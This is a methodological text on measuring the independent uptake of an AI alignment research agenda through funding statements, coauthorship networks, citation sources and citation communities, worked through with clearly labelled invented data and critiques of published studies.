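How much a shared funder matters depends on how it awards its money. A national science agency supports thousands of unrelated groups, so two laboratories that acknowledge its funding may have nothing else in common. A grant specifically for work on the agenda is much better evidence of dependence. The funder's share of the agenda's papers can be compared with its share of other alignment papers from the same years. If both shares are 60%, the figure reflects the funder's role in the field more than any particular tie to the agenda. Grants for criticism should be counted separately because they pay for outside checks on the agenda.

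Funding statements are the natural place to look, but databases miss many of them. Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, looked up 5,004 publications funded by the Dutch Research Council. OpenAlex had funding information for only 78.0% of them, and Web of Science, the best of the databases they compared, had it for 83.1%. In their earlier check of Crossref's records for the same publications, 67% had some funding data, but only 53% named the council correctly.

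Funding data are probably less complete for preprints. OpenAlex finds many funders by extracting them from the text of papers, and Kramer and de Jonge found signs of this extraction for 78% of articles that were free on a publisher's website but only 7% of those free through a repository. Van Eck and Waltman found only two preprint servers that sent funding information to Crossref. As with affiliations, reading the papers is safer for a small corpus.

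Even a complete set of funding statements would miss some support. A nonprofit that pays its staff from a general grant may not mention the grant in each paper, and a fellow may thank the programme without knowing who pays for it. Grant-makers' public lists of awards and the annual reports of nonprofits and fellowship programmes can fill some of these gaps. The award lists usually give dates, so the measurer can see whether a group kept publishing on the agenda after its grant ran out. A group that found other money and carried on is much less likely to have been following its funder's interests.

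## Distance from the founders in the coauthorship network

The measurer needs to know the coauthorship distance of the twelve papers from B and C that have no founding author to judge how independent they are. A paper's coauthorship distance is the smallest number of links between any of its authors and any founding author.

A researcher's coauthorship distance from an agenda's founders can be counted like an Erdős number, which mathematicians have long compared for fun. Anyone who wrote a paper with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős has an Erdős number of 1, anyone who wrote with one of those people but not with Erdős has a 2, and so on. According to Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the average is about 4.7.

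### Building the graph

The nodes are the people who wrote the engaged papers, and the main decision is which of their joint papers should count as links. The corpus of forty papers includes neither the papers that B's leader wrote with the founders nor those that C's authors wrote with B's leader. A graph built from the corpus alone would therefore show no tie between the founders and any of the twenty founder-free papers. To find such ties, the measurer has to look up the authors' other papers, on any subject.

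Counting too many ties is also a problem. If paths can run through anyone who has ever published, nearly every paper will have some tie to the founders. Newman built networks from five years of papers in several databases, and in most of them 80% to 90% of authors belonged to a single connected component. The average distance between two connected authors was 4.6 links in biomedicine and 5.9 in physics preprints. Newman had 26 coauthors, who had written with another 623 people. A reasonable compromise is to let paths run only through authors in the corpus, but to count any paper that two of them wrote together in, say, the previous ten years.

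Only links that existed when the engaged paper came out should count. If a founder reads D's first paper and coauthors a paper with D's authors two years later, that doesn't show that the founders were involved in the first paper.

The calculation is a breadth-first search:

1. Give each founder the number 0.
2. Give a 1 to everyone else who has written with a founder.
3. Give a 2 to everyone still without a number who has written with someone at 1, and continue in the same way until nobody new can be reached.
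4. Give each paper the lowest number among its authors. A paper whose authors have no numbers has no detected tie.

In the example, A's other 21 authors and B's leader are at distance 1. B's other 11 authors and all 8 of C's authors are at distance 2. B's leader is an author on all 8 of B's papers, so those papers are at distance 1.

| Coauthorship distance (invented data) | Groups | Papers | Share |
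|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | B | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | C | 4 | 10% |
| No detected tie | D, E, F | 8 | 20% |

Founder-free papers make up 50% of the total, but only 20% of papers have no detected tie to the founders. Over the four years, the founder-free share was 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, while the share with no detected tie was 0%, 0%, 17% and 38%. Papers with no detected tie first appeared a year after the first founder-free papers and were still a minority in the fourth year.

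Using the lowest distance among a paper's authors is cautious, because a single middle author who once wrote with a founder puts the whole paper at distance 1, even if she only ran one experiment. A paper can also look too distant when a founder supervised the work but isn't listed as an author, because the graph then shows no tie.

### How close is close?

A distance of 1 means that one of a paper's authors has coauthored with a founder. Distances of 2 or 3 are harder to interpret because they depend on how tightly connected the whole field is. In Roytburg and Miller's conference network, only 4.1% of pairs of safety researchers were within three links of each other, and 23.6% were within five. Even so, a distance of 3 is weak evidence of any connection that matters, because only one author needs to be that close to one founder. For example, three founders and a paper's four authors form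 twelve pairs. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one was within three links would be about 39%. Coauthors share many of their contacts, which lowers this figure, while founders usually know more people than average, which raises it.

For papers at distance 1 or 2, the topics of the joint papers matter. Newman traced the shortest path between two colleagues, Duncan Watts and Albert-László Barabási, who both studied social networks and knew each other's work well. The path ran partly through a paper on spin glasses (disordered magnetic materials). Newman took this as a good sign, because it meant researchers in the field had come from different scientific camps and were more likely to hold independent opinions. By the same reasoning, if C's authors wrote with B's leader about computer vision, C's four papers are nearly as good evidence of independence as D's. But if they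 wrote their doctoral papers on the agenda under B's leader, C is better treated as a branch of B.

The age of coauthorship links can also matter. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the effect of removing a link when two people don't write together again within a set time. In some research topics, a limit of five or ten years made little difference. In others, the largest component formed much more slowly, or formed and then broke up.

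In the invented example, an expiry rule could change the result. If B's leader last wrote with a founder six years ago and links expire after five, B and C lose their tie to the founders, and the share with no detected tie rises back to 50%. No fixed number of years is right for every link, since a doctorate under a founder can shape someone's research for decades, so it makes sense to report the result both with and without expiry.

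### Weighting the links

A link from a paper with two authors usually indicates closer contact than a link from a paper with fifty. To allow for this, Newman has each paper with *n* authors add 1/(*n* − 1) to the link between every two of them. Two people who have written three papers together, with two, three and four authors, have a link of weight

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6.

Each joint paper adds 1 to an author's total weight, as if she had divided her time on it equally among her coauthors. The length of a link is then 1 divided by its weight, so close collaborators are a short distance apart. Breadth-first search no longer works, because the path with the fewest links may not be the shortest. A standard alternative that does work is Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the shortest path found so far.

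Roytburg and Miller weighted links only by the number of joint papers, so a paper with fifty authors added as much weight to each link as a paper with two. In Newman's scheme, each link from the fifty-author paper has a weight of 1/49 and a length of 49.

Whole numbers of links are better for the main result because they are easier to interpret than weighted lengths. The weights are useful as a check, for example when a paper is at distance 1 only because one of its authors and a founder both signed a report with fifty names. Such a paper doesn't belong with B's papers.

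### The largest connected component

Coauthorship distance measures how far each author is from the founders. The largest connected component shows to what extent the authors form a single community. It is the largest set of authors who are all linked to one another, either directly or through other coauthors. In the example, it contains everyone at A, B and C, or 44 of the 60 authors (73%).

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight scientific fields from their beginnings. At first the authors in each field worked in small, separate groups. In the fields that succeeded, these groups later joined into one component containing most of the authors. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to shared concepts and techniques, which let people from different groups work together.

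The number of links also grew faster than the number of authors. If a field has *N* authors and *E* links, then

*E* = *A* × *N*^α,

where *A* and α are constants for that field. If α is 1, the average number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is above 1, it rises, and doubling the number of authors multiplies it by 2^(α − 1). The exponents below are from an earlier report on the same project, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*. The last column follows from the formula.

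| Field | α | Change in links per author when authors double |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | −1% |

Cold fusion, the unproven claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature, is the exception. The field had 1,637 authors and 871 publications, but its authors stayed in small groups that never joined into a large component.

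Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, dropped cold fusion and added nanotechnology (exponent 1.36) and sustainability science (1.27). They argue that all nine fields in this later study went through the same kind of transition, much as different liquids boil in the same way at different temperatures. Around the transition, the networks looked like chains of tight clusters, with a few people linking each cluster to the next.

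One failed field is not enough to establish that failed fields stay in pieces. The boundary between fields that have made the transition and those that haven't is also uncertain. In 2008, Bettencourt and Kaiser grouped influenza with cold fusion as a field whose links per author were not growing significantly. In 2015, they counted it among the nine that had made the transition, although its exponent was 1.05 in both reports. They also warned in 2008 that a large component is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, since networks much broader than one field, such as all of arXiv, can develop one too.

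Citron and Way tested the idea on fifty topics, which they identified by using software to sort 189,000 condensed-matter physics preprints by their wording. Of these, 22 developed a dense large component, 17 a looser, tree-like one, and 9 none. (The counts add up to 48.) Ten topics, mostly experimental ones, did form large components when Citron and Way repeated the analysis with Web of Science, which covers experimental work better than arXiv does. Missing papers had hidden the links. The same problem could make D, E and F look less connected than they are, so the measurer should check their publication lists with particular care.

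The size of the agenda also matters. In the 2015 study, the number of authors at the transition ranged from 18 for influenza to 6,285 for sustainability science, and seven of the nine fields had more than a hundred authors when it occurred. An agenda with sixty authors may be too young to have a large component, and four years of data are too few to estimate an exponent.

### Removing the founders

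A large component is weak evidence of spread if it is connected only because everyone in it has written with the founders. The test is to delete the founders from the graph and measure the component again.

In the example, A's remaining 21 authors split into two teams of 11 and 10 that have never written with each other. The largest component is now B and C together, with 20 of the remaining 57 authors. The largest component's share of authors has therefore fallen from 73% to 35%.

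Deleting any well-connected person can shrink a component, so this result needs a comparison. The table is based on the assumption that the rest of B and the rest of C each remain internally connected without B's leader.

| Deleted (invented data) | Authors left | Largest component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 44 (A, B and C) | 73% |
| The three founders | 57 | 20 (B and C) | 35% |
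| B's leader | 59 | 24 (A) | 41% |
| The founders and B's leader | 56 | 11 (the rest of B, or A's larger team) | 20% |

Deleting three authors at random would usually leave the component near 73%, so the founders matter to it. But B's leader alone matters nearly as much as all three founders together. The outside community of twenty people in B and C also depends on B's leader, so it would look more solid than it is to anyone who deleted only the founders.

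Betweenness is a way to find such people without deleting everyone in turn. A person's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other people that pass through her. If two people have several equally short paths between them, Newman divides the credit among those paths. Leaving out B's leader, the component contains 43 people, who form 903 pairs. The leader lies on every path between A and the rest of B (24 × 11 = 264 pairs), between A and C (24 × 8 = 192) and between C and the rest of B (8 × 11 = 88), which is at least 544 pairs, or 60% of the total. If the founders share their links to other people fairly evenly, none of them scores as high. Betweenness therefore identifies the people who connect groups, and they may not be the people who started the agenda.

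Scientists are often connected to the rest of a coauthorship network mainly through one coauthor. In Newman's physics network, an average of 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist passed through just one of their coauthors, and another 17% passed through the coauthor with the next-largest share.

### Cohesion and independence

The two measures conflict over D, E and F. Bettencourt and colleagues consider groups outside the largest component typical of a field that is still forming, but these groups are the best available evidence of independent uptake.

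Suppose D writes a paper with one of the founders in year 5. The largest component grows from 44 authors to 52, or 87% of the sixty, so the agenda looks more mature. But D's later papers are now connected to the founders, so the agenda also looks less independent. Successful agendas will tend to lose their evidence of independence this way, because people who work on the same problem meet at conferences, hire each other's students and write together. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest in the 2008 report that postdoctoral researchers create many of these links, because they move to a new group every few years.

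The conflict mostly disappears if independence is measured when a group publishes its first engaged paper and cohesion is measured in the latest network. D would then count as a group that arrived on its own and later joined the community, which is the best outcome for the founders. Links among D, E and F would be better evidence than links to the founders, because they would show a community forming without the founders' help.

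Cold fusion shows the risk of relying on independence alone. Many unconnected groups may be working on an agenda because outsiders can easily adopt its ideas, or because none of them can build on the others' results. When the groups are new, coauthorship looks the same in both cases. If several years pass and D, E and F still write with nobody else, the second explanation becomes more likely.

### A network of 200 safety papers

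In 2026, a group of doctoral students in the social sciences published a coauthorship network for all of AI safety. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand because they wanted the works that practitioners consider canonical. They started from landmark papers and added others by following social media and forums and by searching for prominent researchers on Google Scholar. They then checked the selection against four expert reading lists.

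More than 95% of the authors belong to a single component, which the students took as a sign of a densely connected community. The way the papers were selected probably explains part of this. Looking up prominent researchers finds papers by people who are already well connected, and the canon is unlikely to include a first paper by an unknown group. Long author lists also raise the figure, because each paper links all its authors, and with 1,815 authors on 200 papers, the average paper must have at least nine. The figure is therefore not a good benchmark for an agenda whose papers come from a wider search.

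The students also found that people with more than one affiliation connect the network. These people were under 10% of the authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, and most had moved between sectors in mid-career. The finding is plausible, but the figures exaggerate it. Someone with a single paper in the corpus always has a betweenness of zero, because all her coauthors are linked to each other. She is also unlikely to have a second affiliation, because the students counted affiliations across an author's papers. People with several papers have more chances to have both a second affiliation and a high betweenness. A fair comparison would be between authors with the same number of papers.

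A second network linked institutions instead of people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers, but elite universities had higher eigenvector centrality, which scores an institution highly if it works with other high-scoring institutions. The students concluded that the large laboratories are insular. If an agenda began at one of these laboratories, a lack of coauthorship ties is weaker evidence of independence than if it began at a university, because the laboratory's staff may have contact with outsiders they rarely write with.

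Readers had several criticisms:

- One thought 200 papers far too few, and estimated that adding the papers listed by fellowship programmes and similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. He also suspected that fellowships explain some of the universities' apparent centrality.
- Another wanted the students to say openly that they had sampled what a particular circle treats as canon. One paper in the corpus, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has about 5,000 citing papers by itself.
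- A third wanted to see a similar network for research on AI capabilities, which this reader regards as the source of the danger.

The students agreed that a larger corpus would be a useful check. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the result, and they replied that every hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion. They thought a capabilities network would be interesting, but that a network for a field like blockchain research would be a stronger test of whether safety is unusual.

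The students also say they used Newman's weighting, but they give the weight of a link from a paper with *n* authors as 1/√(*n* − 1), and Newman's formula is 1/(*n* − 1). Under Newman's formula, each author's links from a coauthored paper add up to 1, however many authors it has. With the square root, they add up to 3 for a paper with ten authors and 10 for a paper with 101. Links from large papers are still weaker than links from small ones, but someone with one very large paper can have a higher total than someone with several small ones. This doesn't affect the size of the component, which depends only on whether links exist, but it could change weighted betweenness or weighted distances.

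### What a network shows by chance

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and concluded that contact between the two fields depends on a small elite. Many patterns in a network would also appear in a random one, so they tested the figure against two null models, using 1,000 random versions of each.

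The first null model keeps every link and shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The top 1% then lie on 52.9% of the paths, so the same few people would connect almost any two groups drawn from this network. Only about 5 of the observed 58 percentage points are specific to safety and ethics.

The second null model keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they lead to. The figure falls to 38.3%, which is roughly what to expect just from some people having far more coauthors than others. The remaining 15 points or so, up to 52.9%, come from clustering among the links. Some clustering is automatic, because a paper with three authors always produces a triangle of links. Newman estimates that this accounts for about half the clustering in his networks. Rewiring individual links breaks up these triangles, so a stricter null model would shuffle authors among papers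 while keeping the number of authors on each paper the same.

Roytburg and Miller also tested how fragile the contact was by deleting the best-connected authors. Once 100 were deleted, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, which they describe as extreme fragility. But it also fell to zero in both null models, likely because 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, most of whom were probably among those deleted. The figures for the top 5% are more useful. After the same deletion, those authors lay on 81.8% of the remaining paths, compared with 77.5% when the labels were shuffled.

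Their evidence for a gap between the two fields is stronger. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled. But even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0%, were that close. The gap therefore reflects both distance between the fields and a difference within them, since the safety community is compact and the ethics community is scattered.

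The same shuffling works for founders. The measurer keeps the graph, picks three authors at random, treats them as the founders and calculates the distances again. If each paper in the invented example has four authors, the result is:

| Papers (invented data) | Actual founders | Three random authors |
|---|---|---|
| At distance 0 | 50% | 19% |
| With no detected tie | 20% | 16% |

The founders sign far more papers than three random authors would, but the 20% with no detected tie to them is close to what almost any three people would give. Most trios include someone from A, B or C, and D, E and F are then usually unconnected to the trio. The 20% therefore reflects a network in several pieces and isn't evidence that outsiders are unusually far from the founders.

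Shuffling authors among papers shows how strongly the work divides into groups. If random teams of four wrote the forty papers, nearly all the authors would end up in one component, and there would almost never be an unconnected group. D, E and F are separate because people mostly write with their colleagues. This comparison is worth reporting alongside the first, which shows whether the founders are special.

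### Authors with only one paper

Roytburg and Miller dropped authors with only one paper, leaving 4,564 of 20,690. They did this partly because some of their measures would otherwise have depended on how many such authors each field had. They acknowledge that their conclusions may be less representative of newcomers.

The rule also raised the share of authors whose work touched on both safety and ethics from 18% to 51%, since someone with several papers has more chances to cover both subjects. A network of established authors can therefore differ considerably from the field as a whole.

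In the invented example, C, D and E had each published one engaged paper by the end of year 3. Dropping one-paper authors then would have left only A and B. The agenda would have seemed to consist of the founders' laboratory and one group led by their former coauthor, just when the first unconnected groups had started publishing on it.

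## Where citations come from and which groups of papers form

Coauthorship distance can be calculated for papers that only cite an agenda as well as for those that engage with it. The external citation share is the fraction of papers citing the founding paper whose authors include no founder, no founder's coauthor and no coauthor of a founder's coauthor. In the invented example, 280 of the 400 citing papers meet this definition, so the share is 70%.

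| Closest author of the citing paper (invented data) | Citing papers | Share of citations | Engaged papers | Engaged, as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A founder | 30 | 7.5% | 20 | 67% |
| A founder's coauthor | 50 | 12.5% | 8 | 16% |
| A coauthor of a founder's coauthor | 40 | 10% | 4 | 10% |
| Nobody within two links | 280 | 70% | 8 | 3% |
| Total | 400 | 100% | 40 | 10% |

Most of the people who cite this agenda are outsiders, but only 8 of the 40 papers that engage with it (20%) are external. The other 272 external papers only mention it in passing. The external share of citations therefore shows how widely the idea is known, but used alone it would make the agenda look far more independent of its originators than it is.

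The usual correction of leaving out self-citations doesn't help much, because it would remove the founders' 30 citations but keep the 90 from people within two links of them.

### How often researchers cite people they know

The 70% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often researchers generally cite people close to them. In *A Small World of Citations?*, Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012) studied eight fields using a database of 2.6 million papers and 50 million references. They sorted references to recent papers into self-citations, citations of people who had written with the citing authors within two years, citations of those people's coauthors, and distant citations.

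Self-citations made up about 20% of references in the natural and medical sciences and about 10% in the social sciences and humanities. (The abstract gives these figures the other way round, but the conclusion agrees with the results that self-citation is much lower in the social sciences.)

These percentages are not a benchmark for the founders' 7.5% in the example, because Wallace and colleagues counted the references that papers make, while the external share is based on the citations that one paper receives. Three founders can write a limited number of papers, so their share of a founding paper's citations shrinks as it becomes well known. It would be better to compare the 7.5% with the founders' share of citations to other agendas' founding papers of similar age and citation count.

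Wallace and colleagues also compared citation rates with those expected if authors picked references at random from their whole field. The table gives some of their results for 1986–95, as multiples of the random rate. The figures for self-citation appear only in the preprint by Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011).

| Field | Self-citation | Citing a coauthor | Citing a coauthor's coauthor |
|---|---|---|---|
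| Biochemistry | 1,818 | 155 | 15.9 |
| Neurology | 888 | 96 | 13.5 |
| Astronomy | 438 | 65 | 8.7 |
| Economics | 352 | 74 | 11.2 |
| Sociology | 141 | 35 | 3.2 |
| History | 234 | 20 | 1.1 |

According to the abstract, there is nevertheless "little tendency to cite those nearby", apart from self-citation. This is partly because most people have few coauthors. An economist may cite her coauthors 74 times as often as chance would suggest and still cite them only occasionally.

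*A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance* (Schulz, Uzzi and colleagues, 2018) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its data for 2010, an author was on average 2.5 links away from a paper citing her, compared with 5.7 links from all papers. It also reports that a paper by the author herself cites her with a probability of about 0.9, and a paper by a former coauthor with a probability of about 0.1. Schulz and colleagues rescaled their probabilities, and these two add up to roughly 1, so the nine-to-one ratio is probably more reliable than either number.

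The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because both found that people cite those near them far more than chance would predict. Neither can show that personal contact causes this. Coauthors usually work on the same topic, so they would often cite each other even if they had never met. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their multiples tend to be high in a large field with many independent topics. Schulz and colleagues compared citing papers with papers in every field, which makes the problem worse.

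Researchers measuring an agenda's spread can reduce this problem by looking only at papers on the same subject. If the founders' coauthors cite the founding paper in half of their papers on overseeing AI systems, and everyone else does so at the same rate, social ties aren't needed to explain the coauthors' citations.

Long author lists also affect the result. When Wallace and colleagues kept only papers with five authors or fewer, the share of distant citations rose, the share from coauthors and their coauthors fell, and self-citation stayed the same. The external share is therefore worth calculating both with and without links from very long author lists.

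### Citation-Constellation

Classifying 400 citing papers by hand would take days. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* presents Citation-Constellation, a free tool that classifies all the citations to one researcher's work by the closest tie it can find between each citing paper and the researcher.

| Layer | Tie between the citing and cited authors | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same person | 0 |
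| 1 | Coauthors | 0.2 |
| 2 | Coauthor of a coauthor | 0.5 |
| 3 | Same department, institution or parent organisation | 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 |
| 4 | Link through the citing venue's editors or committee | 0.05 to 0.4 |
| 5 | None found | 1 |

Layer 4 does not work yet. From the other layers the tool calculates two scores, called BARON and HEROCON:

BARON = 100 × external citations / classifiable citations

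HEROCON = 100 × sum of the weights / classifiable citations

BARON is the percentage of citations that are external. In the invented example it is 70, assuming none of the 280 external papers comes from a founder's institution. HEROCON also includes partial credit for nearby citations, so it is 100 × (50 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.5 + 280) / 400, or 77.5.

The tool treats the gap between the scores as a sign of dependence on an inner circle, and a gap below 3 as a sign of overwhelmingly external impact. This fails when the founders write most of the papers. If only the founders cited their work, both scores and the gap would be 0. For the 40 engaged papers in the example, BARON is 20 and HEROCON is 29. The gap of 9 falls in the tool's "moderate" range, although 80% of these papers come from within two links of the founders.

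The paper states that its weights are guesses, and at least one contradicts the paper's reasoning. The paper treats coauthorship as a stronger influence on citation than working in the same department, but it gives a colleague's citation a weight of 0.1 and a coauthor's 0.2. A lower weight means a bigger discount, so the coauthor's citation should have the lower weight.

Layer 2 may also have a problem. According to the paper, the tool builds its coauthorship graph from the researcher's own publications. Everyone on those publications is a direct coauthor, so the graph can't contain coauthors of coauthors. The tool found 13 direct coauthors and nobody at distance 2 in a demonstration on the developer's own record. Unless it also collects the coauthors' other papers, it will count citations from distance 2 as external, which would raise the share in the example from 70% to 80%.

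#### Citations that the tool cannot classify

The tool labels a citation "unknown" if it finds no coauthorship tie and lacks the affiliation data needed to check for an institutional one. An early version counted these citations as external, which inflated the scores of researchers with incomplete records. The current version leaves them out of both scores.

This creates a different bias, because self-citations and coauthors' citations are never classed as unknown. If affiliations are missing for 80 of the 280 external papers in the example, BARON becomes 200 out of 320, or 62.5%, although the citations haven't changed. It is better to report a range, here from 50% if all 80 papers come from the founders' institutions to 70% if none do. The range could be wide for an alignment agenda, since databases often lack affiliations for preprints.

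Nobody has yet tested the scores against evidence of why people cite. According to the paper, nearly everyone in a community of fifty people may be a coauthor's coauthor, so a low external share can reflect the field's small size. For a study of uptake, the tool's most useful output is probably its audit file, which lists every citation with the reason for its classification so that a person can correct mistakes.

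### Three ways to link papers

The external share doesn't show whether the outsiders read each other. For that, the measurer needs the links between the papers themselves. Papers can be linked in three ways:

- **Direct citation:** one paper cites the other.
- **Co-citation:** a later paper cites both.
- **Bibliographic coupling:** both papers cite the same earlier work.

Co-citation depends on citations from later papers, so it is of little use for recent work. In the invented example, 16 of the 40 engaged papers came out in year 4, so hardly anyone has had time to cite them. Bibliographic coupling relies on shared references, so it works as soon as a paper is published. *Co-Authorship and Bibliographic Coupling Network Effects on Citations* (Biscaro and Giupponi, 2014) uses coupling to estimate the size of an article's research community and whether the article bridges separate strands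 of work.

Coupling needs an adjustment when the papers all belong to a single agenda. All 40 papers in the example cite the founding paper, so all 780 pairs share at least one reference. The measurer should leave out the founding paper and anything else that nearly every paper cites.

Direct citation is the best evidence that one group is building on another's results. But coupling can reveal groups that work in parallel. If D and F share many references but never cite each other, they may have reached the same problem separately.

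### Modularity

The 40 engaged papers in the example cite one another 120 times, not counting their citations of the founding paper.

| Citing papers (invented data) | Citations of papers with a founder | Citations of founder-free papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a founder | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Founder-free | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 84 | 36 | 120 |

Modularity measures how far a network divides into separate groups. It is the share of links that fall inside the groups, minus the share that chance would put there. If the network has *m* links, and group *c* has *L* internal links and *d* link ends, then

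modularity = the sum over all groups of [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²].

Each link has two ends, so the 120 citations have 240. Papers with a founder have 2 × 48 + 48 = 144 of them, and founder-free papers have 2 × 24 + 48 = 96. Therefore

modularity = [48/120 − (144/240)²] + [24/120 − (96/240)²] = .04 + .04 = .08.

Sixty percent of the citations stay inside a group, compared with 52% expected by chance, which gives a modularity of .08. The highest possible modularity for two groups is .5, so these two are barely separate. With only 120 citations, the share inside the groups could easily vary by four or five percentage points by chance, so even this small separation is uncertain.

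A low value is mostly good news because it means the founders and outsiders contribute to one literature. A value near .5 would mean they had almost stopped citing each other. The outsiders would then be very independent, but it would be doubtful whether they were still working on the same agenda.

### The Leiden algorithm and its resolution setting

This calculation used groups chosen in advance. An algorithm can instead look for citation communities, which are groups of papers joined by more citation links than chance would give, without knowing who the founders are. A common choice is the Leiden algorithm, which researchers at Leiden University published in 2019. In outline, it works as follows:

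1. Put each paper in a group of its own.
2. Move papers between groups whenever this improves a score such as modularity.
3. Look inside each group and separate any parts that are poorly connected to the rest.
4. Treat each remaining group as a single node, and repeat until no move improves the score.

The older Louvain algorithm lacks the Leiden algorithm's refinement step and can return a group made of pieces with no links between them. The Leiden algorithm makes some choices at random, so two runs can give different groups. The measurer should run it many times and record how often each pair of papers ends up together.

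The resolution setting, usually written γ, multiplies the chance term in the formula, so a higher γ gives more and smaller groups. In the example, keeping all 40 papers together scores 1 − γ, and splitting them by whether they have a founder scores .60 − .52γ. The split scores higher only if γ is above .83. At the standard setting of 1, the split scores .08 and the single group scores 0, but at .8 the split scores .18 and the single group scores .20.

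Nothing about the agenda determines the right setting, so a claim that outsiders have formed their own community is credible only if the community appears across a range of settings.

Modularity found by an algorithm also can't be compared with the .08 above, because the algorithm picks the best of an enormous number of possible divisions. It would probably find one scoring about .3 even if the 120 citations were random. Its score has to be compared with the scores it gets on a null model, in which the citations are shuffled. *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes* (Kuhn, Perc and Helbing, 2014) used a suitable null model for a different question about physics papers. It randomised the citations but kept the papers' order in time, so no paper in the shuffled network cited a later one.

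### Whether outsiders build on one another's work

In the example, founder-free papers make 60 citations, and 24 of these (40%) go to other founder-free papers, which suggests that the outside work may sustain itself. If outsiders cited only the founders, they would depend on the founders for new results to use or dispute, and would probably run out of work if the founders stopped. When outsiders test and extend each other's papers, each new paper can prompt another group to write one.

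Timing has to be taken into account, because early outsiders had only the founders' papers to cite. Suppose each founder-free paper makes three citations, picked at random from the engaged papers of earlier years. In year 2, all the earlier papers had a founder. In year 3, 2 of the 12 earlier papers were founder-free, and in year 4, 8 of the 24 were. The expected number of citations between founder-free papers is

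(2 × 3 × 0) + (6 × 3 × 2/12) + (12 × 3 × 8/24) = 15.

The actual number is 24, which random picking would produce less than once in a hundred tries.

But some of the 24 may come from groups citing themselves. Based on publication dates, B, C, D and E could cite their own earlier papers up to 28 times, so self-citation could account for all 24. Random picking would give about 11 citations between different outside groups. If only 10 of the 24 were between groups, outsiders would be citing other outside groups no more than chance predicts, and B would probably account for most of the excess.

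A measurer should therefore count only citations between groups. Those among D, E and F are the most informative because these groups share no coauthors. The measurer should also read all 24, which can be done in an afternoon, because a passing mention of another outsider's paper is no better evidence than a passing mention of the founders.

### The CSET clusters

The best-known attempt to find AI safety research through citation communities is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), now mostly of historical interest. Toner and Acharya used the Map of Science, a database in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) groups papers by their citation links. They looked for work on robustness (keeping AI systems from failing in unusual conditions or under attack), interpretability (understanding how models work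 inside) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want instead of specifying it directly).

They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and cut the list to 13. They then judged a random sample of papers from each and dropped the clusters where less than 40% seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

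| Area | Clusters kept | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% and 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

The method found relevant papers that used none of the keywords, because papers on the same topic cite each other whatever words they use. But its estimates are rough. For one reward-learning cluster, the main text lists 81% of papers as relevant and the appendix lists 56%. This 25-point difference is well beyond the stated margin of 10 points.

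The clusters are also too coarse to isolate a single agenda. The smallest of the eight had 435 papers, so an agenda with forty would not show up as its own cluster. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, probably the field's best-known early list of technical problems, was outside all eight, in a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI. The most-cited work in that cluster was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*.

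CSET updated the map before the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their earlier form. Toner and Acharya could name a fairly similar successor for each, so the research topics had not vanished. But new papers add citation links, which can change how even old papers are grouped. Someone who tracks an agenda by a cluster's number may mistake a change in the map for a change in the research. It is safer to save the list of papers and check what fraction of them stay together in the next version.

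#### Newer counts

*Still a drop in the bucket*, a later and broader count of safety articles by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that AI safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, to about 2% of all AI research. Toner and Acharya's cluster-based estimate had been less than 1%. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

Growth of 312% in five years is about 33% a year, faster than the 20% that the *Shallow review* estimates for the field. At 33%, the invented agenda's 4 papers in year 1 would have become about 9 by year 4. It has 16, so it is outgrowing the field even at the higher rate.

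The Observatory's Research Almanac has newer figures, for 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language safety articles, 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. *Still a drop in the bucket* put the American share at 30%. Moving the period by about a year can hardly explain this drop, so the data or the way of identifying safety articles probably changed too.

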